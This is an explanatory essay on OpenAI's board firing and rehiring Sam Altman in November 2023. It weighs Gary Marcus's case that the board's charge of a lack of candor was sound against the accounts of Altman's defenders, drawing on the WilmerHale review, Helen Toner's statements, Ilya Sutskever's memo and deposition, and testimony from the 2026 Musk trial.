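# Gary Marcus on Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI and the question of his candor

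## How OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and took him back

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday, November 17, 2023, its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive and one of the founders, saying that he had not been candid with them. By the following Tuesday night Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were losing their seats. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the technology OpenAI sells, has argued that the board meant what it said, and that its quick defeat showed why outsiders need to oversee the company. Altman's defenders think the board handled the firing badly and nearly destroyed a successful company. Judging between these views requires knowing how OpenAI worked in 2023, because very few companies have worked that way.

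### A nonprofit in charge of a business

Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to match people at most intellectual work, would benefit all of humanity. The founders said they would pursue this without needing to earn a financial return.

The cost of computing made that plan hard to sustain. The most dramatic results in the field were coming from systems that used the most computing power, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. A traditional nonprofit could hardly raise that much, so in March 2019 OpenAI created a commercial arm, OpenAI LP, which it described as a "capped-profit" company. Investors could put money in and employees could hold something like startup shares,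 but each could earn only up to a cap. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled this capped-profit subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the subsidiary, and only directors without one could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, from May 2023, Altman likewise said that the directors owed their duty to the mission and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors." Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors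 did not, on paper, have to consider shareholders who would lose money if they fired a popular chief executive.

In practice they depended on one investor. Microsoft gave OpenAI $1 billion soon after the subsidiary came into being and had put in $13 billion by the time of the firing, according to Capital Brief's *Nadella says Sam Altman will join Microsoft in AI research role* (2023). It also helped provide the computing power that OpenAI's systems ran on. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and OpenAI's website told investors that it would be wise to think of their money as a kind of donation. But each new model cost more than the last, and OpenAI had to keep raising funds to build it. That need, as Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* pointed out during the crisis, gave Microsoft a practical leverage that it lacked on paper. (OpenAI has since replaced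 this structure. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds shares in the business and, according to Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, still controls it.)

The board had eight members in 2019 and six by November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; the company's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Altman had told the Senate six months earlier that independent directors held a majority, but they now held exactly half the seats, too few to remove a chief executive unless an insider joined them. Sutskever joined them, and "the old board" here refers to these four.

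### Five days in November

O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported the account of the firing that Brockman published that same evening. Altman joined a video meeting at noon on Friday with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Shortly afterward, Sutskever told Brockman in a separate call that he was off the board as well.

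The public announcement from OpenAI (2023) explained the firing in one sentence. It said that after "a deliberative review process," the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. The board added that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead.

Candor requires more than not lying. Directors who don't run a company day to day rely on the chief executive for much of what they know about it, so if he leaves out something they need, they can be as helpless as if he had lied. The old board's phrase could cover lies, omissions or both, and the announcement contained no example. When reporters asked what the alleged lack of candor was about, OpenAI declined to answer. Employees, investors and the press therefore had no details they could use to check a serious accusation.

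The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It expected Brockman to stay as president and report to her, but he quit within hours. Microsoft, which had not expected the firing, said it remained committed to Murati and her team.

Murati spent the weekend trying to bring Altman and Brockman back, while investors and staff pressed for the same thing. The talks broke down on Sunday, November 19, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Murati has since defended her actions. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart had she not moved quickly, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

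Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues," would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, and promised them the resources they needed. He also said he looked forward to working with Shear. By Monday, OpenAI employees who resigned in protest would no longer have to look for work, as they would have on Saturday. They could follow Altman to a company that already had the money and the computers, and which, according to Colwell, in *'I was astounded'*, had agreed to match OpenAI's pay.

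On Monday, the staff sent the directors an open letter calling them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and complaining that the board had replaced Murati against the company's best interests. The signers wanted the directors out and Altman back. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported their warning that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft. Early reports counted more than 500 signers out of about 700 employees. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

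One of the names was Sutskever's. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X, three days after telling Altman he was fired. Even without his support, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner kept legal authority over the company because they were three of the four remaining directors. They held out through Monday, but the company was close to losing its employees.

The letter is good evidence that the old board could not keep OpenAI together without Altman. It is much weaker evidence about his candor, since the directors had not made their grounds public. Many employees also had money at stake. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that the firing put the deal in doubt.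 Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale would go ahead after all, for up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more. Gulf News reported that it closed the following year at the full valuation. None of this proves that people signed for the money. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at directors who would not explain themselves, and the number of signatures does not show why people signed.

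### What each side gave up

Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI reached what it called an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce who had also chaired Twitter's board, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, also joined. D'Angelo was the only director to remain from the old board, as Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

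During the talks, Altman asked for a board seat and the directors refused, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks 'ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class'* (Confino, 2023). Brockman returned to the company but not to the board. Altman also agreed to an independent review of what had happened, which would presumably cover his own conduct.

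Altman was formally reinstated on November 29, as Metz (2023) reported that evening in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. Altman and Taylor gave the remaining terms in messages to the staff, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Murati returned to her post as chief technology officer, and Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board. Taylor promised to recruit more directors and strengthen the company's governance. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer during the affair.

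Taylor and Summers made up the committee overseeing the review, and on December 8 Taylor announced that they had chosen two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Neither man had taken part in the firing, so neither had his own decision to defend, but both owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. D'Angelo, the only remaining director who knew firsthand why the old board had acted, was not on the committee.

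*A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023), drawing on press coverage at the time, noted that the old board had included academics and researchers, while the new members' experience was largely in business and technology. Only one of Altman's four opponents remained on the board he came back to, and the other members could outvote that opponent. The old board had kept him and Brockman off the new board and secured an inquiry. After two weeks of announcements, no one at OpenAI had told the public what Altman was supposed to have withheld. Some of the people involved have since answered questions about it under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in the spring of 2026. By then, insiders called the five days "the Blip," according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026).

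### Gary Marcus

Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber later bought. For years he has argued that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are an unreliable basis for reasoning and will not lead to AGI by themselves. He calls them "autocomplete on steroids." Altman has publicly mocked him for these views.

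Six months before the firing, on May 16, 2023, Altman and Marcus testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Altman offered OpenAI's structure as a reason for trust: "We are governed by a nonprofit." A few minutes later, Marcus read out the founders' promise to work free of financial pressure, told the senators that OpenAI was now largely beholden to Microsoft, and said, "Missions drift." He therefore had doubts about the arrangement well before it broke down, and they influenced how he saw the firing.

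Marcus followed the crisis from press reports and posts on X and wrote about it in his newsletter as it happened, drawing on friends in the industry and his own time running a startup. "I'm not on the inside," he told Colwell on the Tuesday evening, a few hours before the settlement, adding that much of what he was saying was speculation and could be wrong. Some of his predictions were wrong. When the talks collapsed on Sunday, he wrote that Altman was out and that the share sale to Thrive would presumably not close. In the interview he said that OpenAI was now likely to fail. Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday morning, and the employees' share sale went ahead at an $86 billion valuation.

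## Marcus's reading of the firing and the readings that favor Altman

Marcus was at first unsure whether the old board had a case. On Sunday, November 19, he wrote that investors and employees were about to undo the directors' decision, and that this might imperil OpenAI's mission "if there was any substance at all to the Board's concerns." Mollman (2023) quoted the remark that afternoon in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert Gary Marcus*. Six months later Marcus considered it settled that the directors had said Altman was not candid because he wasn't. He reached that conclusion in steps, some better supported than others.

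### From a guess to an argument

Altman was involved in many companies, and the directors knew it. Marcus's first theory, which he gave Colwell on November 21, was that they had learned something about one of those companies that conflicted with OpenAI's mission and that Altman had not properly disclosed. "I don't know if it's correct," he said, "but that remains my theory." The theory had some basis in news reports that Altman was seeking billions of dollars for a company to make AI chips. The technology journalist Casey Newton had pointed to those reports a day earlier in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and had asked what Altman had told the board about his ventures, and when.

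A rival rumor was that a technical advance had frightened Sutskever. Marcus doubted this because directors worried about the pace of research could have called a meeting and asked Altman to change course. The board had acted so fast that it looked unprofessional, and he inferred that something recent and specific had prompted the firing. His inference is plausible, but people also act fast when they expect the other side to organize against them.

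In early December, in a newsletter essay called *Not consistently candid*, Marcus argued by elimination, starting with three explanations that were popular on X. The first was that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest because he ran his own chatbot business, Poe. The second, which Marcus attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, was that an inept board had staged a palace coup over a difference of opinion. The third came from the commentator Mike Solana and amounted, in Marcus's telling, to the claim that Toner was a communist. None of them allowed that the directors might have had a legitimate complaint. That left the explanation that the board had given its real reason, which Marcus jokingly called "a really dopey one."

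The D'Angelo theory deserved to be rejected. On his return, Altman (2023) wrote on X that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, had stepped out of decisions where appropriate and had even offered to leave the board. Altman had a motive to be gracious because he now answered to D'Angelo, but he gave more detail than graciousness required.

The rest of Marcus's elimination is weaker, because the theories don't exclude one another. An inept board could still have caught its chief executive misleading it. Marcus also chose the least plausible version of the ideological explanation. Understanding AI had offered a much better one during the crisis: Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and the directors had reportedly grown uneasy about how quickly Altman was turning research into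 products. The Columbia Journalism Review still treated that tension as a leading theory on November 30.

People closer to the events had by then disputed part of it. Shear wrote on X, in a post quoted by Platformer, that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," so a quarrel over safety probably wasn't the immediate cause. The directors' beliefs could still have mattered, since people who think a technology could be catastrophic will probably be less forgiving when the man building it leaves things out.

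Marcus had some positive evidence too. Charles Duhigg had just reported in *The New Yorker*, citing a source familiar with the events, that Altman had set directors against each other to try to get Toner off the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarized the story. Duhigg's report was the first account of the directors' thinking to go beyond their own announcement, and it matched the announcement.

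Marcus found the other item himself. At the Senate hearing in May, Senator John Kennedy had asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Marcus, who was testifying beside him, later worked out that Altman had a stake in Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, and that Y Combinator had a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI called the indirect holding small. Marcus guessed it was worth tens of millions of dollars and said Altman had told the senators half the truth.

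The online essay *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, the most careful public case for doubting the charges against Altman, includes his full exchange with Kennedy. Kennedy was half joking, the question came out of nowhere, and Altman's words were literally true. Even so, anyone listening would have concluded that Altman had no financial stake in the company, and being candid includes not leaving out relevant facts. The larger problem for Marcus is that Altman was speaking to senators, and he may have given them a false impression about Y Combinator while the directors knew all about it.

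### What Altman's concessions can prove

Marcus's most ingenious argument concerns the deal that brought Altman back. He first made it in an email to Colwell on the morning of the settlement and expanded it in the December essay. Under the deal, Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman agreed to an investigation. Marcus doubted that Altman would have conceded any of this if there had been no legitimate complaint against him.

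But Altman could have accepted every term of that agreement even if he had done nothing wrong. He needed the consent of three hostile directors to return, and each further day put customers and the employees' share sale at risk. The directors refused to give him a board seat, but going without one was a small concession for getting the company back, particularly if he expected to regain the seat later, as he did within four months. Keeping D'Angelo on the board gave the departing directors one person they trusted.

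The investigation may count slightly the other way, because someone with a lot to hide has more reason to resist one. The journalist Ronan Farrow said in a 2026 interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that it was the outgoing directors who insisted on the investigation as a condition of leaving.

Observers at the time disagreed about who had conceded more. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that Altman's return was "not an all-out victory," while Fortune (2023) reported that he had "secured a more favorable board." Marcus acknowledged that Altman "could be innocent of the charges, whatever they were." The terms suggest that the directors believed their own complaint, even if they were mistaken, because people who had invented a pretext would hardly demand that outside lawyers go through the record.

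### Swisher and the "clod of a board"

Swisher had better sources than Marcus and broke much of the news. On the night of the firing she called it a "badly managed coup de Sam," in posts that Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* collected. Her sources described a split between OpenAI's commercial side and a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. One person in Altman's camp called the firing a coup, and someone else told her it was the right move. She also reported that Sutskever was at the center of the firing, after growing tension with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence" (Tsai, 2023).

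Within days, Swisher was arguing as well as reporting. She told CNN that the contest between speed and safety was a "false dichotomy" because Altman talked about the technology's problems more than most people in the industry, according to Slashdot's *Does OpenAI's Origins Explain the Sam Altman Drama?*. Disconnect's *Kara Swisher's story about Sam Altman is falling apart*, a hostile piece by the technology critic Paris Marx, reports that she also called the directors incompetent on CNN and said they should resign. Marx adds that she dismissed descriptions of Altman as manipulative and headstrong because he sounded like a typical Silicon Valley chief executive.

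The insults came with a serious argument, which was that the directors had made an accusation that could end a career and would not give one example. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reported that even Shear, whom they had just hired, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told employees the day after the firing that it had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board." Lightcap needed to calm a frightened staff, and a breakdown in communication is not far from a lack of candor. But both he and Shear were in a better position than Marcus to know what evidence the directors had.

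Marcus asked Swisher on X how the board's statement fitted her story. By his account she brushed him off and then blocked him when he persisted, although he admits that "for a little while she even had me going." He returned to the quarrel in May 2024 in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, where he quoted her verdict that "a clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery" and argued that she should have disclosed a friendship with Altman and stepped aside. As evidence he cited an event on her book tour at which Altman had interviewed her. On with Kara Swisher's *How did Kara Scoop OpenAI, and More on Burn Book* is a recording of that event, which took place months after the coverage he was complaining about. In the memoir she was promoting, Swisher wrote that she had come to "know and like" Altman since 2005. That is a good reason to check her reporting against other people's,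 though it doesn't make any particular report of hers false, and Marcus named several newspapers and magazines that he thought had dug deeper.

The two disagreed less about the facts than their tempers suggest. Newton had already combined their positions during the crisis. He thought the directors had "got almost everything wrong" but had been right to worry about the terms on which companies build AI, and that their silence had made Altman the hero of the story. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who trusted Altman much less than Newton did, also called the firing a "massive error" by the directors. Altman was known to relish this kind of fight. He held no equity, so he would lose nothing if the company fell apart, and the staff could walk out with him. The directors lacked the full support of their own interim chief executive and were unwilling to justify the firing. I think the best account of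 what was known in 2023 is this middle view, that the directors had a real grievance but offered no evidence, did not warn the people who mattered and had no workable plan for the following week.

### The WilmerHale summary

On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had finished its review and that Altman would rejoin the board. The firm had interviewed dozens of people, including members of the previous board, and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which both sides have quoted since.

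Much of what WilmerHale found favored Altman. It found that the old board did not fire him over concerns about product safety, security, the pace of OpenAI's work, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. It also found that the directors acted hastily, without a full inquiry, without telling key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. They did not foresee that firing him would destabilize the company. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

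Other findings supported the old board. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion," that a breakdown in trust between them and Altman had led to the firing, and that the November 17 announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales." So the complaint about candor was the actual reason for the firing, as Marcus had argued in December.

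This gives each side less support than it would like. The directors stated their reason honestly, but they may have been wrong. And "did not mandate removal" probably means only that nothing Altman did legally obliged the board to fire him, so he could still have misled the board. As *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* points out, law firms in such inquiries usually report facts and legal conclusions and let the client decide whether an executive deserves to stay.

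The same essay makes a better argument for Altman, which is that Taylor and Summers kept him even though they knew what the lawyers had found. Presumably the three directors who joined that day knew it too. If WilmerHale had found flagrant lying, all of them would have been risking their reputations by backing a liar. I give this argument some weight, though less than the essay does, because by March 2024 everyone had seen what firing Altman did to OpenAI. A director could think he had misled the old board and still vote to keep him.

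The inquiry itself also drew complaints. One person interviewed by the lawyers told *The Washington Post* that the lawyers had offered no way to share information confidentially, and Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign that nobody was eager to find wrongdoing. OpenAI did not release a full report, and Farrow has since said that the law firm never put one in writing. Companies usually keep such investigations private, but OpenAI's own summary can't settle whether its chief executive told the truth, because the company had the most to lose.

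### Marcus widens the charge

In May 2024 Marcus began to base his argument on Altman's and OpenAI's public conduct. OpenAI had demonstrated a voice assistant whose voice, Sky, reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. The company denied modeling the voice on hers. Johansson then disclosed that Altman had twice asked her to provide the voice, which OpenAI had never mentioned, according to Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* (2024).

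In *The OpenAI board was right*, Marcus called the denial a lie, pointing out that Altman had posted a reference to *Her* within hours of the demonstration. He grouped the denial with the Senate answer and the reported maneuver against Toner and concluded, "It's a pattern." In Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, Newton wrote that the old board's charge "seems worth revisiting."

Altman's post shows that he knew people would hear Johansson, but not that OpenAI copied her voice, because a company can hire another actress and be delighted with the resemblance. His omission of his two approaches to her is more telling, since the old board's phrase was about this kind of failure to mention relevant facts he knew. Still, he was addressing the public, six months after the firing. The omission can make the directors' account easier to believe, but it isn't evidence of what he told them.

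The pattern Marcus described became looser as he added examples. *What should we learn from OpenAI's mistakes and broken promises?*, published on May 26, lists nine failings. Some concern disclosure, such as exit contracts that discouraged former employees from criticizing the company. Others, such as training on copyrighted work without consent or Murati's evasive answers to an interviewer, are general complaints about OpenAI and have little to do with whether Altman was candid with his directors.

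### The exchange in *The Economist*

That same day Toner and McCauley published an essay in *The Economist* defending their decision and arguing that AI companies should not govern themselves. Two days later Toner said on a podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it. Marcus treated her account as the "end of story."

Taylor and Summers answered in *The Economist* on May 30. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) quotes them as saying that Altman had been "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact, and had worked well with his managers. They cited WilmerHale's finding that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing. Toner had complained that the board did not know about the launch of ChatGPT beforehand. Taylor and Summers replied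 that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

Marcus replied the same day in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accusing directors Taylor and Summers of attacking a strawman. The old board had never said it fired Altman over an immediate danger. It had said he was not candid, and Taylor and Summers never used the word "candid." They quoted WilmerHale's list of things that had not caused the firing but left out the next sentence, in which the lawyers attributed it to a loss of trust. Taylor must have known of this finding, since he had told reporters in March that the review found "a significant breakdown in trust," as quoted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's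 *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

This is the best thing Marcus wrote about the affair, and its main point is right. Clearing Altman of a charge about safety doesn't clear him of one about honesty. The two subjects are also more closely connected than the new directors implied in their reply. If a chief executive gives his board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, the board has a problem with his candor whether or not any product is dangerous.

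But Marcus overreaches in a couple of places. Toner and McCauley had raised safety themselves, citing the departure of senior safety staff as a bad sign for OpenAI, so Taylor and Summers did not invent the subject. "Highly forthcoming" and the reply about ChatGPT are also both statements about candor. The first, however, describes how Altman treated a different board, and it would be surprising if he had not been forthcoming after an episode that had taught him the possible consequences of concealment.

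Marcus also concluded that Altman's own actions must have played at least some role in the breakdown in trust, because OpenAI had not dismissed it as a figment of the directors' imagination. An omission from a company's summary is weak evidence for this, but the conclusion is modest, and Altman had already conceded something like it. In March he had apologized for his dealings with one former director, saying he could have handled the situation "with more grace and care," though this admits only to clumsiness, which is much less serious than deceit.

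By June 2024, Marcus and Altman's defenders disagreed about whether Altman had misled the old board and about what his return showed about governance. The first question depends on what he told particular directors and what he kept from them. On the second, Marcus thought his return showed that people with money at stake could overrule a board doing its job, while Altman's defenders saw a company recovering from a board that had done its job badly. Answering the first question does not settle the second, because Altman could have deceived directors who then handled his removal badly, or been honest with them and still been impossible for any board to remove.

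## What the board was told, and what later evidence shows

In a podcast interview released on May 28, 2024, Toner, who had been a director since 2021, gave the first detailed account of what Altman had supposedly kept from the old board. According to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said he had withheld information and misrepresented events at the company for years, and had lied outright "in some cases." By her account, he always had an innocuous explanation when directors challenged him, and the four who fired him eventually could no longer believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

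Some of her examples are much more serious than others. Two books, a magazine investigation and a lawsuit have since added evidence, though much of it comes from the same few people.

### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

"We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said. By "we" she presumably meant the directors who didn't work at OpenAI, since Brockman and Sutskever almost certainly knew about the launch. She wasn't under oath, but the new board didn't contradict her when it replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model already open to the public. Altman might not have thought such a launch worth mentioning. A chief executive should tell his board about a new product, but few people expected this one to become famous, and the lapse alone would be a poor reason to fire anyone.

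The OpenAI Startup Fund is harder to excuse. The $175 million venture fund carried OpenAI's name but legally belonged to Altman. According to Fortune (2024), Toner complained that Altman never told the directors he owned it while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. He gave up control of the fund in April 2024.

Keach Hagey, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, described the directors' surprise about the fund in a 2025 book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, gives Altman's answer that he did not benefit from the fund. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, adds Altman's explanation that the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons. Both may be true, but neither explains why he didn't tell the directors. They needed to know about the fund to decide whether OpenAI's restrictions on directors with a financial interest applied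 to him, even if he made no money from it. The claim that he didn't tell them rests on their word, though nothing in his explanations contradicts it.

### Safety reviews

Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions." Hagey's book gives the clearest example. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was meant to approve certain releases and changes to their models beforehand. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner later found that it had approved only one.

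The charge is that Altman made a specific false statement to directors about something they couldn't easily check. Documents could probably settle whether the statement was false, since the committee presumably kept a list of its approvals. The public account relies on Hagey's report of what Toner discovered. Even if Toner was right about the approvals, Altman could have been repeating what someone had told him.

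The second incident is less clear. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint safety board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft at first denied to *The New York Times* that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman in April 2026.

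The accounts differ over Altman's part in it. In Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Altman allowed the test and did not tell the directors about the breach. In Madhyamam's summary of *The New Yorker*, OpenAI had advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead anyway, and OpenAI's leadership did not hear of it at the time. McCauley learned about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not brought it up. Whether Altman withheld something the directors plainly needed depends on whether he knew about it by then.

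The journalist Karen Hao also reported a breach of the safety board's rules in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an adaptation in *The Atlantic*, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the adaptation, the directors had discovered that Altman "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues," including the breach. Hao's reporting supports the general complaint, but the quoted passage does not show what Altman knew about India.

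The best evidence about safety reviews is Murati's video testimony, which jurors saw in May 2026 during Musk's lawsuit. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no," as Harrison Dupré reported. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that she had checked with the OpenAI lawyer Jason Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing." The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and Mowshowitz reports that Kwon denied having said what Altman attributed to him.

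Murati's testimony is firsthand and sworn, unlike most of the evidence in this affair. But Altman made the statement to an executive, and the directors heard about it from someone else. Her testimony makes Toner's charge more believable, though it doesn't show that Altman misled the board.

### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper that judged the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, more favorably than OpenAI's. Toner says that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to force her out, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. Hagey reports that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave because of the paper, and that McCauley had said no such thing.

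If this is true, it is much worse than failing to mention a product launch. A chief executive who invents one director's opinion to get rid of another is interfering with the people who are supposed to supervise him. Mowshowitz thinks this alone required the board to fire Altman, and it is hard to see how the directors could have kept relying on him.

The dispute is over whether Altman claimed McCauley had said something she hadn't. Wanting Toner to leave was not in itself a sign of bad faith. Sutskever, who led the case against Altman, at one point supported removing her, and he thought that publishing the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He said so under oath on October 1, 2025, in testimony for Musk's lawsuit. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of that testimony.

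The deposition is little help on that point. Sutskever was supposedly the person who heard the false statement, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked what he and Altman had said about Toner leaving, he replied that he didn't remember the specifics. McCauley can say what she told Altman, but she wasn't necessarily there when Altman spoke to Sutskever. The remaining evidence is Toner's statement, Hagey's reporting and the earlier *New Yorker* report that Altman had played directors against each other. The charge is credible, but the public evidence for it is weaker than such an important charge requires.

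### Sutskever's memo and its sources

The directors also had a 52-page memo from Sutskever, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and pitting them against each other. Sutskever, who believed the directors should fire Altman, testified that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo only to those three directors, using a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of their discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear."

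When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever where the evidence came from, he said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not asked Kwon about the safety review or spoken to the other people whose experiences he described. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." Sutskever also wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he didn't check with Lightcap. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, says that he made Altman choose between his two jobs and did not fire him.

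He admitted that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board. The experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge," though he said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view. He also used the word "lying" broadly, for example to describe Altman telling him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. That is a serious fault in a manager, but it could come as easily from avoiding an argument as from intending to deceive.

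Mowshowitz argues from Hagey's reporting that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. The deposition suggests a third possibility, that the directors believed secondhand reports, some of which were wrong. Murati's testimony has made this less likely for the events she saw herself. She said under oath that Altman was "not always" candid with her, undermined her and set executives against each other. But the memo relied heavily on Murati, and Mowshowitz presumes that Hagey did too, so the memo and the book may not independently confirm her account.

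All these witnesses also had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, but both helped bring Altman back in 2023, which makes them unlikely to join a campaign against him. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes Sutskever's trial testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time." When he gave his deposition, Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. If money influenced him, it should have made him gentler toward OpenAI.

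Toner is defending a decision that led to the loss of her board seat. Sutskever also recalled that she was the director who most supported a proposal, made the weekend after the firing, to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Altman's job and reputation depend on people believing him.

For their 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people, well beyond this small group, and spoke with Altman many times. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found "not one smoking gun" but an accumulation of smaller incidents. Farrow said most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. Colleagues remembered that he had apparently claimed to be a champion ping-pong player and then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman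 said the claim was probably a joke.

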